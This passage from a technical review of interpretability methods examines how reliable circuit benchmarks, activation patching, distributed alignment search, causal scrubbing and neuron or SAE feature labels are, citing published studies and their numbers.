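If a method's detection rate is as low as EAP's recall of 0.33, a failed search hardly changes the odds that a mechanism exists. Edge recall only approximates the rate at which a method detects mechanisms, because a method that misses some edges may still find enough others to reveal the mechanism. But a negative claim about a particular component, such as "this head plays no part", depends directly on component-level recall. A negative result is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher shows that the same method finds a comparable mechanism where one is known to exist.

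### Are built networks a fair test?

The main objection to these benchmarks is that researchers can't be sure which algorithm a network learned in ordinary training, but a network forced to learn a particular algorithm may differ from ordinary ones in ways that affect the result. A high score on InterpBench therefore can't replace careful checks on the network researchers want to explain.

Built networks are probably easier to explain in some ways. Each performs a single task, and the circuits in the 16 main networks have between two and eight edges, whereas some circuits found for the IOI task in GPT-2 small have more than a thousand. Gupta and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in such simple networks won't find it in a large language model either.

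This reply works only if built networks are easier in every respect that matters to the method. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained them until every patching test succeeded. EAP relies on gradients, so its low scores may partly reflect how the networks were trained. EAP-IG also uses gradients but did well, so the problem doesn't affect all gradient-based methods equally.

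Gupta and colleagues also checked how closely their networks resemble ordinary ones trained on the same tasks. For the task of computing the fraction of "x" tokens, the divergence from an ordinary network's weight distribution was 0.16 for their network and 6.87 for the compiled one, where 0 means identical. They then removed the parts that ACDC rejected at various thresholds and compared the effect on accuracy. Across five tasks, the correlation with ordinary networks was 0.80 for their networks, 0.57 for compiled ones, and 0.86 for networks trained without the penalty on spare parts, whose keys are unreliable. The difference between 0.80 and 0.86 is small, but it is what one would expect if making the key more certain makes the network somewhat less realistic.

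ACDC generally found circuits more easily in the compiled networks than in the more natural ones. If detection gets harder as networks become more natural, InterpBench's recall figures are more likely to overstate than understate how well these methods detect circuits in ordinary language models.

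## Causal tests: what interventions establish and how they mislead

Most evidence for mechanistic claims comes from interventions such as ablation and activation patching. A successful intervention rules out the main worry about probes, which is that the information a probe finds has no effect on the model's output. But interventions have their own weaknesses, some of which can make false claims look true.

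### Four tests, from loosest to strictest

| Test | What the researcher does | What they measure | False claims it can reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Replaces one part's output and leaves the rest running | Loss of performance | "This part is needed", when the model does as well without it |
| Circuit-only run | Keeps the proposed circuit and replaces everything outside it | Faithfulness to the full model | "These parts are enough", when something essential is missing |
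| Interchange intervention | Copies the activation that supposedly holds an intermediate result from one run into another | How often the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts | "This part holds that result", when swapping it has a different effect |
| Causal scrubbing | Replaces activations throughout the network with ones from inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent | How much performance survives | "This part uses only that information", when it also uses something else |

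A claim can pass an ablation or a circuit-only run even if the researcher doesn't know what the parts do. Removing a part that many behaviours depend on will also damage the behaviour under study. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, list this lack of specificity among the reasons causal findings often fail as explanations. Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing are stricter because they require the researcher to state an algorithm, so a wrong account of the right parts can fail.

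Even a clear effect supports only a limited claim. Joshi and colleagues describe a researcher who makes a model refuse more requests by changing the activations in one layer. This shows that intervening there changes refusal on the prompts tested, but not that the researcher has found the model's refusal mechanism or that the same change would work against new attempts to get around refusals.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

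Interchange interventions copy an activation from a model's run on one input, the source, into its run on another, the base. Researchers then check whether the same swap in the proposed algorithm gives the same output.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why the choice of activations to swap matters. Their smallest example is a network that computes whether two inputs are both 1. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two hidden neurons mixes both inputs. The network adds the two neurons' values and outputs yes if the sum is above 1.8.

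Suppose the proposed algorithm stores each input separately and then checks that both are 1. The base input is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's first stored value with the source's gives (1, 1), so the algorithm outputs yes. Swapping the first neuron in the same way gives a sum of only 1.54, so the network still outputs no and doesn't match the algorithm. But undoing the rotation before the swap and restoring it afterwards gives a sum of 1.88, and the network outputs yes. The network therefore stores the inputs separately, but along directions that don't line up with its neurons.

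Nobody knows the right rotation for a large network in advance, so Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns one. The researcher states an algorithm, picks a layer and decides how many dimensions each intermediate result may occupy. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, but not the network, to make as many swaps as possible have the predicted effect. The share of swaps that have this effect is called interchange accuracy.

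The team tried DAS on a network that decides whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs contain equal objects or neither does. DAS reached 100% interchange accuracy in the first layer for an algorithm that first works out whether the objects in each pair are equal, while an exhaustive search over groups of neurons reached only 60%. A rival algorithm that stores the first object gives the same answers on all ordinary inputs, so an ordinary test of behaviour could not have separated the two. Its interchange accuracy, however, stayed around 50%, which is chance.

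A set of directions can score 100% on an intervention test and still be mislabelled. Geiger and colleagues next studied a version of BERT that classifies whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a set of directions that seemed to store whether the first word implies the second, again with 100% accuracy. The team then found that this set split almost perfectly into two smaller ones, each recording the identity of one word, so the model was storing the two words there rather than the relation between them. The equality network passed the same check because its stored results did not split into separate objects. All these accuracies are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to learn the rotation, so they are probably somewhat too high.

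Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, extends swapping to test a whole explanation. Suppose someone claims that the S-Inhibition heads in the IOI circuit pass on only the position of the repeated name. Replacing their output with output from a prompt about different people should then not hurt performance, as long as the repeated name is in the same position. If performance drops, the heads must carry something else that the model uses. This claim would probably fail, because Wang and colleagues found that the heads also carry some information about which name was repeated.

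Causal scrubbing is a stricter test when the explanation rules out more. An explanation that treats no two prompts as equivalent allows no replacements, so it can't fail. An explanation with errors can also pass if the researcher compares only average performance and the errors help on some prompts as much as they hurt on others.

### A patch that works through a dormant route

DAS searches for directions that have the right effect when patched. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that DAS can find a direction the network does not normally use. They call this an interpretability illusion, a term for explanations that pass the usual checks but do not describe the network's computation.

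For example, suppose one activation is 1 on input A and −1 on input B, but nothing later in the network uses it. A second activation is 0 on both inputs, but raising it to 1 would switch the network's output from B's answer to A's. The first is disconnected and the second is dormant, so neither explains why the network answers A and B differently.

Patching from A into B along a direction v, where v has length 1, means moving B's activations along v until they project onto it as far as A's do:

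patched B = B + (v·A − v·B)v

Here A = (1, 0) and B = (−1, 0). Take the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. Then v·A is 1/√2 and v·B is −1/√2, so the difference is √2 and

patched B = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Patching has moved the first activation from −1 to 0 and raised the second to 1, a value it never takes in normal use. Only the second change affects the answer. Patching along either axis alone would do nothing, because the first activation has no effect on the answer and the second doesn't differ between the inputs. Patching along the diagonal works because it uses the difference in the first activation to change the second.

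Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used DAS to look for a single direction that records which of the two names comes first, then patched in its value from prompts with the names in the opposite order. If the direction records this, the patch should make the model choose the wrong name. They searched both the layer 8 MLP, which the original IOI study had found to contribute little, and the residual stream just after it (the running total to which each layer adds its output).

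| What the team patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part later layers can't read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the Name Movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

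A fall of 100% would leave the model with no preference between the names on average. The MLP direction has a sizeable effect, but most of that effect disappears when the direction's disconnected part is removed. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right answer. The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all its effect without its disconnected part. It is also similar to the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. DAS therefore found an illusory direction and a sound one in the same model.

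The MLP result held on prompts with new names, objects, places and templates, so overfitting does not explain it. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. The effect therefore can't depend on anything that layer learned. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components, and recommend looking in the residual stream, where no signal can bypass the patch.

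### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that a sound explanation can also count as an illusion by this definition. They used a three-neuron network that Makelov and colleagues had built to illustrate the problem. Given an input x, the network's hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second activation plus the third, which equals x. The third neuron carries the input, while the first is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant.

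Makelov and colleagues patch activations from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1. Patching the third neuron gives an output of 5, as it should. Patching along the diagonal between the first two neurons gives hidden activations of (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5. They call the third neuron faithful and the diagonal illusory.

Wu and colleagues pointed out that the third neuron's direction also has a part that doesn't affect the output, since a rise in the third neuron has no effect if the second falls by half as much. When they removed this part, the patch produced an output of 1.8 instead of 5, achieving only 20% of the intended change. The faithful direction therefore fails the check meant to detect illusions.

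The 20% figure depends on whether the vector is rescaled after part of it is removed. Removal shortens the vector, and patching along a shorter vector changes the activations less. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, brings the faithful neuron's output back to 5. But the illusory diagonal then also gives 5, because this network's output layer reads only one direction and whatever remains of either vector must lie along it. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful neuron. The check can't separate the two directions by either method, so the objection holds for the three-neuron network. It is weaker for GPT-2 small, where later layers can read 768 of the MLP's 3,072 dimensions and the check gave very different results for the two learned directions.

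Wu and colleagues also doubted that Makelov and colleagues had found an illusion in GPT-2 small. They regard 4.2% of answers switching as a failure to find anything, and warn that a fall in logit difference can exaggerate an effect. For example, if a model's confidence drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Here the logit difference fell from a much higher value, about 3.5, so the direction did shift the model's preference. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often send the same signal, and that three with an effect this size would reverse the answer.

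A similar experiment on facts is more open to criticism. Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, that made it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They learned and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues noted that such a direction supports only the uninteresting algorithm "give the source's answer" and might not work for any other fact.

Both teams agree that the layer 8 MLP plays little part in passing on the order of the names. Wu and colleagues measured an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two teams disagree about whether DAS itself leads researchers to false claims or does so only when they misuse it. A team that required high interchange accuracy would have rejected the MLP direction, which a team that looked only at logit differences might have published.

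Requiring high interchange accuracy lowers the false-alarm rate, but it also lowers the detection rate because it can miss parts that work together. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, each attention head in layer 8 scored 0% on its own, although the heads' combined output scored about 48%.

### Backup components and stored facts

Ablation can also miss important components because others may take over their role, as the Backup Name Movers did in the IOI circuit. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues that found such compensation in large language models.

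Backups also make it easy to misread a positive result. After the Name Movers are ablated, a Backup Name Mover has a large effect on the answer, so a researcher might conclude that it does the same job in normal use. Measuring each head's direct effect in an otherwise intact network, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids this mistake. Researchers can also ablate heads in combination, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and even testing every pair would not have revealed a group of three Name Movers with eight backups.

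Research on editing facts also shows that changing a part can have an effect without revealing the part's normal role. Meng and colleagues (2022) located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching, and changed them with ROME, a method that makes a small edit to one MLP's weights. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing did not predict where editing works. Edits also worked in layers where, according to tracing, the fact was not stored.

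Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation based on the similarity between ROME edits and patches. ROME replaces an MLP's output matrix W with W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For an activation x, this adds (b·x)a to the output. A patch along v adds (v·x′ − v·x)Wv, where x′ is the activation from the other input. Both add a fixed vector to the output, scaled by how far the activations project onto one direction. An edit, like a patch, can therefore use a dormant route.

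In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the team could closely match ROME's edits by intervening on a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction that the output matrix maps to zero, every score fell below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means the model gives the new answer a probability of 1.

It is fine for an editing method to use a dormant route, because the method's purpose is to change the model. A successful edit is good evidence that the layer can influence the answer, but weak evidence about where the original answer came from, so it doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact.

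### Mappings that fit any algorithm

DAS considers only rotations, so it assumes that the network stores each intermediate result along straight directions. Some results may be stored in more complicated ways, which more flexible mappings could capture. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that with no limit on flexibility, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it, under fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that each layer preserves all the information about the input, that for every possible output each layer has some activation that produces it, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

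Roughly, this is possible because the mapping can run the algorithm itself. If the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible mapping can recover it, compute the algorithm's answer after a swap, and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer. Interchange accuracy is then 100% whether or not the network follows the algorithm.

Such mappings can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested a simple IOI algorithm on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, then outputs the name that wasn't repeated. With a flexible mapping, interchange accuracy was 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping scored close to 100% both before and after that point.

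The random models are a null model for the claim that a model computes the order of the names in this way. The false-alarm rate α for flexible mappings is therefore close to 1 on these prompts, so passing the test barely changes the odds that the claim is true.

The test is more informative if it uses new names or allows only linear mappings. When Sutter and colleagues tested the mapping on names it had not seen in training, interchange accuracy was low. A mapping that works only for familiar names has probably memorised them. Linear mappings also followed the largest model's progress on the task much more closely than nonlinear ones did, although they sometimes scored higher than the model.

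Geiger and colleagues had already tried DAS on random networks for the task with two pairs of objects. Accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. So restricting the search to rotations lowers α but does not guarantee a low α. It also lowers the detection rate if the network stores something non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between the two risks.

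### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Researchers often explain a component by replacing it with a simpler version and checking that the network still behaves the same. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether that agreement extends to new kinds of data.

They trained small transformers to close brackets correctly in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They scored the models only on closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. The original models were nearly perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on sequences with deeper nesting than in training.

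The team then simplified the second attention layer, in one version by reducing the vectors that determine where the head attends from 32 dimensions to as few as four. The simplified model gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar arrangements but often differed on new ones, where the original was still right. A researcher who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

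Another version made the head attend only to its highest-scoring token. This version matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so a researcher relying on it would have overestimated the model. The IOI circuit had the same fault when it outscored GPT-2 small on prompts that repeated both names.

The gap also appeared in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Their simplified versions were less faithful on other programming languages. The size of the gap varied with the kind of prediction, and Friedman and colleagues suggest that it is largest when a model must use one feature precisely. Most well-known circuits perform tasks of this kind.

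### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Circuit-only runs have another problem, because replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, published in October 2026, tests whether this can make a worse circuit look better. It covers ten InterpBench networks and four language-model tasks with published circuits: IOI, choosing a later year, completing Python documentation and forming acronyms.

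The team compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely a circuit's probabilities matched the full model's. They measured behaviour on another 100 prompts by how often the circuit gave the full model's answer or, for the task with years, a correct answer. A pair counts as misranked if the more faithful circuit scored worse on behaviour.

To rule out faults in the search methods, the team first made circuits by swapping random parts in and out of the known ones. When they replaced signals from outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, faithfulness misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs on the four language-model tasks. The rate depended heavily on the type of ablation. On the task with years, using zeros instead raised it from 4.4% to 53.4%. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse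 by 25.5 percentage points on average.

They then ran four search methods 30 times on each task: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep. The table gives the results for the four language-model tasks, again with activations from other prompts.

| Search method | Pairs misranked | Average loss of behaviour in misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 percentage points |
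| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 |

Faithfulness therefore ranked the behaviourally worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Choosing at random would pick the worse circuit in at most 50% of pairs, so the score is informative but unreliable. Two other faithfulness measures, based on differences in logits and in probabilities, had similar overall rates of 16.4% and 17.6%.

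Most of these mistakes were small. With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is a single prompt, so a different sample might reverse many of the closest pairs. Across all three types of ablation, all three faithfulness measures gave the better score to a circuit that was at least five points worse in 144 of 15,948 comparisons, or 0.9%. A researcher choosing between two circuits from the same search will usually lose little by picking the one with the better score, but a small difference in faithfulness is weak evidence that one circuit is better.

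To find out why the score makes mistakes, the team selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits from all 14 tasks. In each pair, one circuit was worse by at least half a point but had the better faithfulness score on both sets of prompts. Without changing the circuits, the team restored the full model's own activations on some of the connections outside them. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one such change gave the better circuit the better faithfulness score on both sets of prompts. Restoring about 5% of the groups of connections, typically those leading into a single component, was enough in 60 pairs.

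This is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to the errors. The figure of 96 is weaker evidence than it seems because the team tried up to 50 combinations for each pair, and some combination might reverse almost any close ranking. It would help to know how often the same search overturns correct rankings. Restored activations can also supply information the circuit would not have computed, so the procedure diagnoses the problem but does not provide a better score.

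The behavioural measure is also limited, because it comes from circuits running with replaced signals and because a circuit can give the right answers by a different mechanism from the model's. The experiments therefore show that faithfulness can be a misleading measure of how well a circuit reproduces behaviour, but they do not measure how often relying on it leads to the wrong mechanism.

### How far each test should move the odds

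Passing a test multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the Bayes factor, (1−β)/α. This can't exceed 1/α, so a test that half of the plausible false claims would pass can at most double the odds. The factor also depends on the detection rate, 1−β. In Gupta and colleagues' networks, 69% of the true circuits passed a circuit-only run at 80% accuracy. A pass would therefore multiply the odds by about 3.5 if 20% of false circuits also passed, but by only 1.15 if 60% did.

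The same result can be strong evidence for one claim and almost none for another. Few of the false-alarm rates are known, so the table's last column gives judgements based on the failures described above.

| Result | Claim | How far the odds should move |
|---|---|---|
| An ablation lowers performance | The part matters on these prompts | A long way |
| An ablation lowers performance | The part carries out a particular step | A little, since a part can matter for many reasons |
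| A circuit-only run matches the model | These parts are enough under this ablation | A long way |
| A circuit-only run matches the model | This is the model's only circuit for the task | Hardly at all, since very different circuits also pass |
| A rotation gives high interchange accuracy on new names and templates | The layer holds a value that works as the algorithm says | Substantially, but less in very wide layers |
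| A rotation gives high interchange accuracy on new names and templates | The label on that value is correct | Moderately, until someone checks whether the value splits into simpler ones |
| A flexible mapping gives high interchange accuracy on familiar names | The network follows the algorithm | Hardly at all, since random networks also pass |
| A specific explanation survives causal scrubbing | The parts use only the stated information | Potentially furthest, depending on how much the explanation rules out |

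Passing several tests is stronger evidence than passing one only if the tests don't share a weakness. Suppose 200 claims are true and 800 are false, and 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones pass a circuit-only run. That leaves 160 of each, for a PPV of 0.50. If an interchange test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, 128 true and 32 false claims pass both, and PPV rises to 0.80. But suppose the false claims passed the circuit-only run because replaced activations had switched on a dormant route, and 80% of them pass the interchange test for the same reason. Then 128 true and 128 false claims pass both, and PPV stays at 0.50.

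## Feature claims: whether neuron and feature labels replicate

Labels for single neurons and features far outnumber published circuits, because describing a circuit takes a lot of work. In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and a single SAE can add tens of thousands of features in one layer, which is too many to check by hand.

A label such as "days of the week" can imply several claims, and one can be true when the others are false. The weakest is that the neuron or feature activates on days of the week and nothing else. Some researchers also take the label to mean that the network represents the feature as a distinct unit, so a second SAE trained on the same network should find it too. Others expect that changing the feature will change how the model handles days of the week.

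### How researchers label a unit

Labelling usually starts from the passages on which a unit activates most. A person or a language model describes what those passages have in common, and a model then tests this label by using it to predict the unit's activations on other passages.

The passages that activate a neuron or feature most strongly may differ from those that activate it weakly, and all of them come from whatever text the researchers used. Any ten passages are also likely to share several properties, so more than one label will fit. Labels can also be vague. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) quotes the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should activate on question marks. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contained the phrase "related to".

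Scoring often fails to catch these errors. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The error can show up only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five will is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The label would almost always get a perfect score, although the neuron does not activate on half of what the label covers.

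SAE features can also fail to activate on inputs that their labels cover. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a feature in Gemma-2-2B for words beginning with S. It did not activate on "short" because a separate feature for that word activated instead. When researchers ablated the separate feature, the model's preference for the right first letter dropped sharply. SAE training can favour this arrangement because it rewards using fewer features at a time. The S feature's strongest examples would all still fit its label, so nobody reading them would notice that it misses "short".

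### One neuron in four collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much a label can depend on the text used. They looked at how neurons in BERT's final layer responded to about 625,000 sentences from the question site Quora, two samples of Wikipedia, and novels.

On the Quora questions, neuron 221 activated most on sentences asking what a song means. On one of the Wikipedia samples, it activated most on sentences that began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, it activated most on sentences about characters taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. A researcher who had used only one of these collections could have been confident in the label they gave the neuron. Across the four collections, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

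The team also compared neurons with random directions in BERT's activations. Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were random or were the ones that most strongly activated a neuron or direction. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of 25 neurons, 82% of 33 random directions and 14% of 29 sets of random sentences. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference between neurons and random directions, but annotators found patterns far more often for both than for random sentences.

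Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the layout of BERT's activations. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ from one collection to the next.

A clear pattern in one collection is therefore almost no evidence that a neuron stands for that concept, because a random direction would probably show one too. But some directions do seem to have a more general meaning. The team checked whether the frequency of common words rose or fell steadily along each neuron's direction. In a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. About 1.6% of pairs changed in the same direction in all four collections, where chance would produce practically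 none. The strongest examples alone would not show which patterns are general, but repeating the search on other text would rule out many that are not.

### Precision and recall of model-written labels

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's best neuron labels. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of all labelled neurons. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted it and wrote sentences containing them. The team also searched a large body of text for anything else that activated each neuron.

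On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the words its label covered (precision), and the label covered 50% of the words that activated the neuron (recall). The neuron labelled "days of the week" activated in a sentence about Wednesday but not on "Thursday", and it activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, labelled "color-related words", did not activate on "magenta".

The labels did contain real information. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with zero when the team paired labels and neurons at random. Most of the labels must be false if they are taken to mean "this neuron activates on these words and no others". Many may be acceptable under a looser reading, but the averages don't show how many would meet any particular standard.

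Choosing the labels with the highest original scores would not have helped, because those scores had a correlation of −0.1 with F1 within this group. The group included only scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation less likely.

Some of the trouble may come from labelling single neurons when the network spreads a concept over many. When Huang and colleagues trained a probe on 16 neurons with similar labels, F1 rose to 0.73. But a probe on 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69, so little of this score depended on the labels.

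### Training the same SAE twice

Many researchers hoped that SAEs would solve this problem by finding the units the network itself uses. If SAEs do find them, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn mostly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights.

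The features of an SAE have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to match the two lists. They used an algorithm that pairs the features one-to-one and maximizes the average cosine similarity between partners, and ran it separately for the encoder and the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of different sizes as well as different seeds. They matched features using only the decoder and allowed several features to match the same one.

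| Comparison | Model | Features per SAE | Share with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues, new seed | GPT-2 small | 3,072 | 94% |
| Leask and colleagues, larger SAE against smaller | GPT-2 small | 1,536 against 768 | 57% |
| Paulo and Belrose, new seed | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, new seed | Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | 30% |

The gap between 94% and 42% is probably due more to the SAEs than to the matching rules, since Paulo and Belrose found that a looser rule made little difference. Leask and colleagues used small ReLU SAEs, an older design that penalises the total activation of all features, while Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK ones, and that smaller dictionaries were more consistent than larger ones.

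Training more SAEs recovers some of the missing features, but slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one SAE still had no match in the other eight. Unmatched features had lower label scores on average, but some scored well, so a good label score does not mean that another training run will find the same feature. For example, a feature labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" scored 0.865, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

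In the comparison by size, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 features (43%) had no close match in the smaller one. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE reconstructed activations considerably worse when that phrase appeared. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so many of them must carry information that it lacked. The share of unmatched features depends on the cut-off for a close match, which Leask and colleagues set at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after exploratory analysis.

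Larger SAEs also combine features. Where a small SAE has one feature for "blue" and another for "square", a larger one can store "blue square" as a single feature, which scores better on sparsity because only one feature has to be active. Leask and colleagues tested for this by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. "Einstein" accurately describes when that feature activates, but the first SAE can't establish that the feature is one of the model's basic units.

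### Stable and unstable features

An average match rate can be the same whether all features are somewhat unreliable or some are reliable and others are not. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. The average reappearance rate was about 75%, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other runs or almost none.

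| SAE design | Average active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.88 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the designs with more stable features reconstruct the activations less accurately. Longer training improves stability only up to a point, and the share of unstable TopK features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

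The labels of stable and unstable features also differ. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the automatic labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% of the unstable and 32% of the stable. GPT-5 was 88% accurate at telling from the label alone whether a feature was stable. A reader could therefore reasonably consider a feature less likely to reappear in another training run if its label describes part of a word.

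Several teams have tried to make SAEs more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable features. According to *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), Jedryszek and Crook added penalties on the SAE's weights, which increased the share of features that recurred across seeds and made steering more reliable.

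SAE runs can also agree because they started from the same initial values. Shi and colleagues report that this explains the agreement between runs of the archetypal SAE, a design that had no advantage when the starting points were independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of the public Gemma Scope collection that all its SAEs started from the same seed, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent runs.

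### Coffee and coffins

Most of these studies compare SAEs with one another, but Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce a well-known demonstration. In 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and changed the model's output by turning features up or down. Ronge and colleagues could not access that model, so they used Llama 3.1 8B with public SAEs and automatic labels.

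The basic results reproduced. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly in sentences more closely related to coffee. Turning the feature up made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of cocktails, and turning it down removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast. Some more abstract features also worked, including one for regret and sadness and one for "would have" and similar phrases.

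Other labels were wrong. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". A feature for "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also activated on exposure in photography. One labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responded to "cup of poison" but not to the word "coffee" alone. Another, labelled as being about climate change, was active on almost 97% of tokens.

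Features with similar labels were hard to tell apart. Layer 18 had five features related to coffee, and the team wrote a list of ten terms to fit each label. If the labels described real differences, each list should have produced the strongest response in the feature it was written for. Only two of the five did, compared with an average of one expected by chance.

The effect of steering also depended on the layer and the strength. Steering worked best in the middle layers, while changes to early layers made the output chaotic and changes to late ones had little effect. A small increase in a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a larger increase produced tennis.

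Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so their results can't show what share of labels is wrong. They argue that even a few easily found failures matter if people want to use these methods for safety. A feature can be valid even when its label is wrong. When the team turned down the "coff" feature, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin", as one would expect if the feature represents those letters. The result was evidence against the original label but supported a corrected one.

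### Predicting interventions from labels

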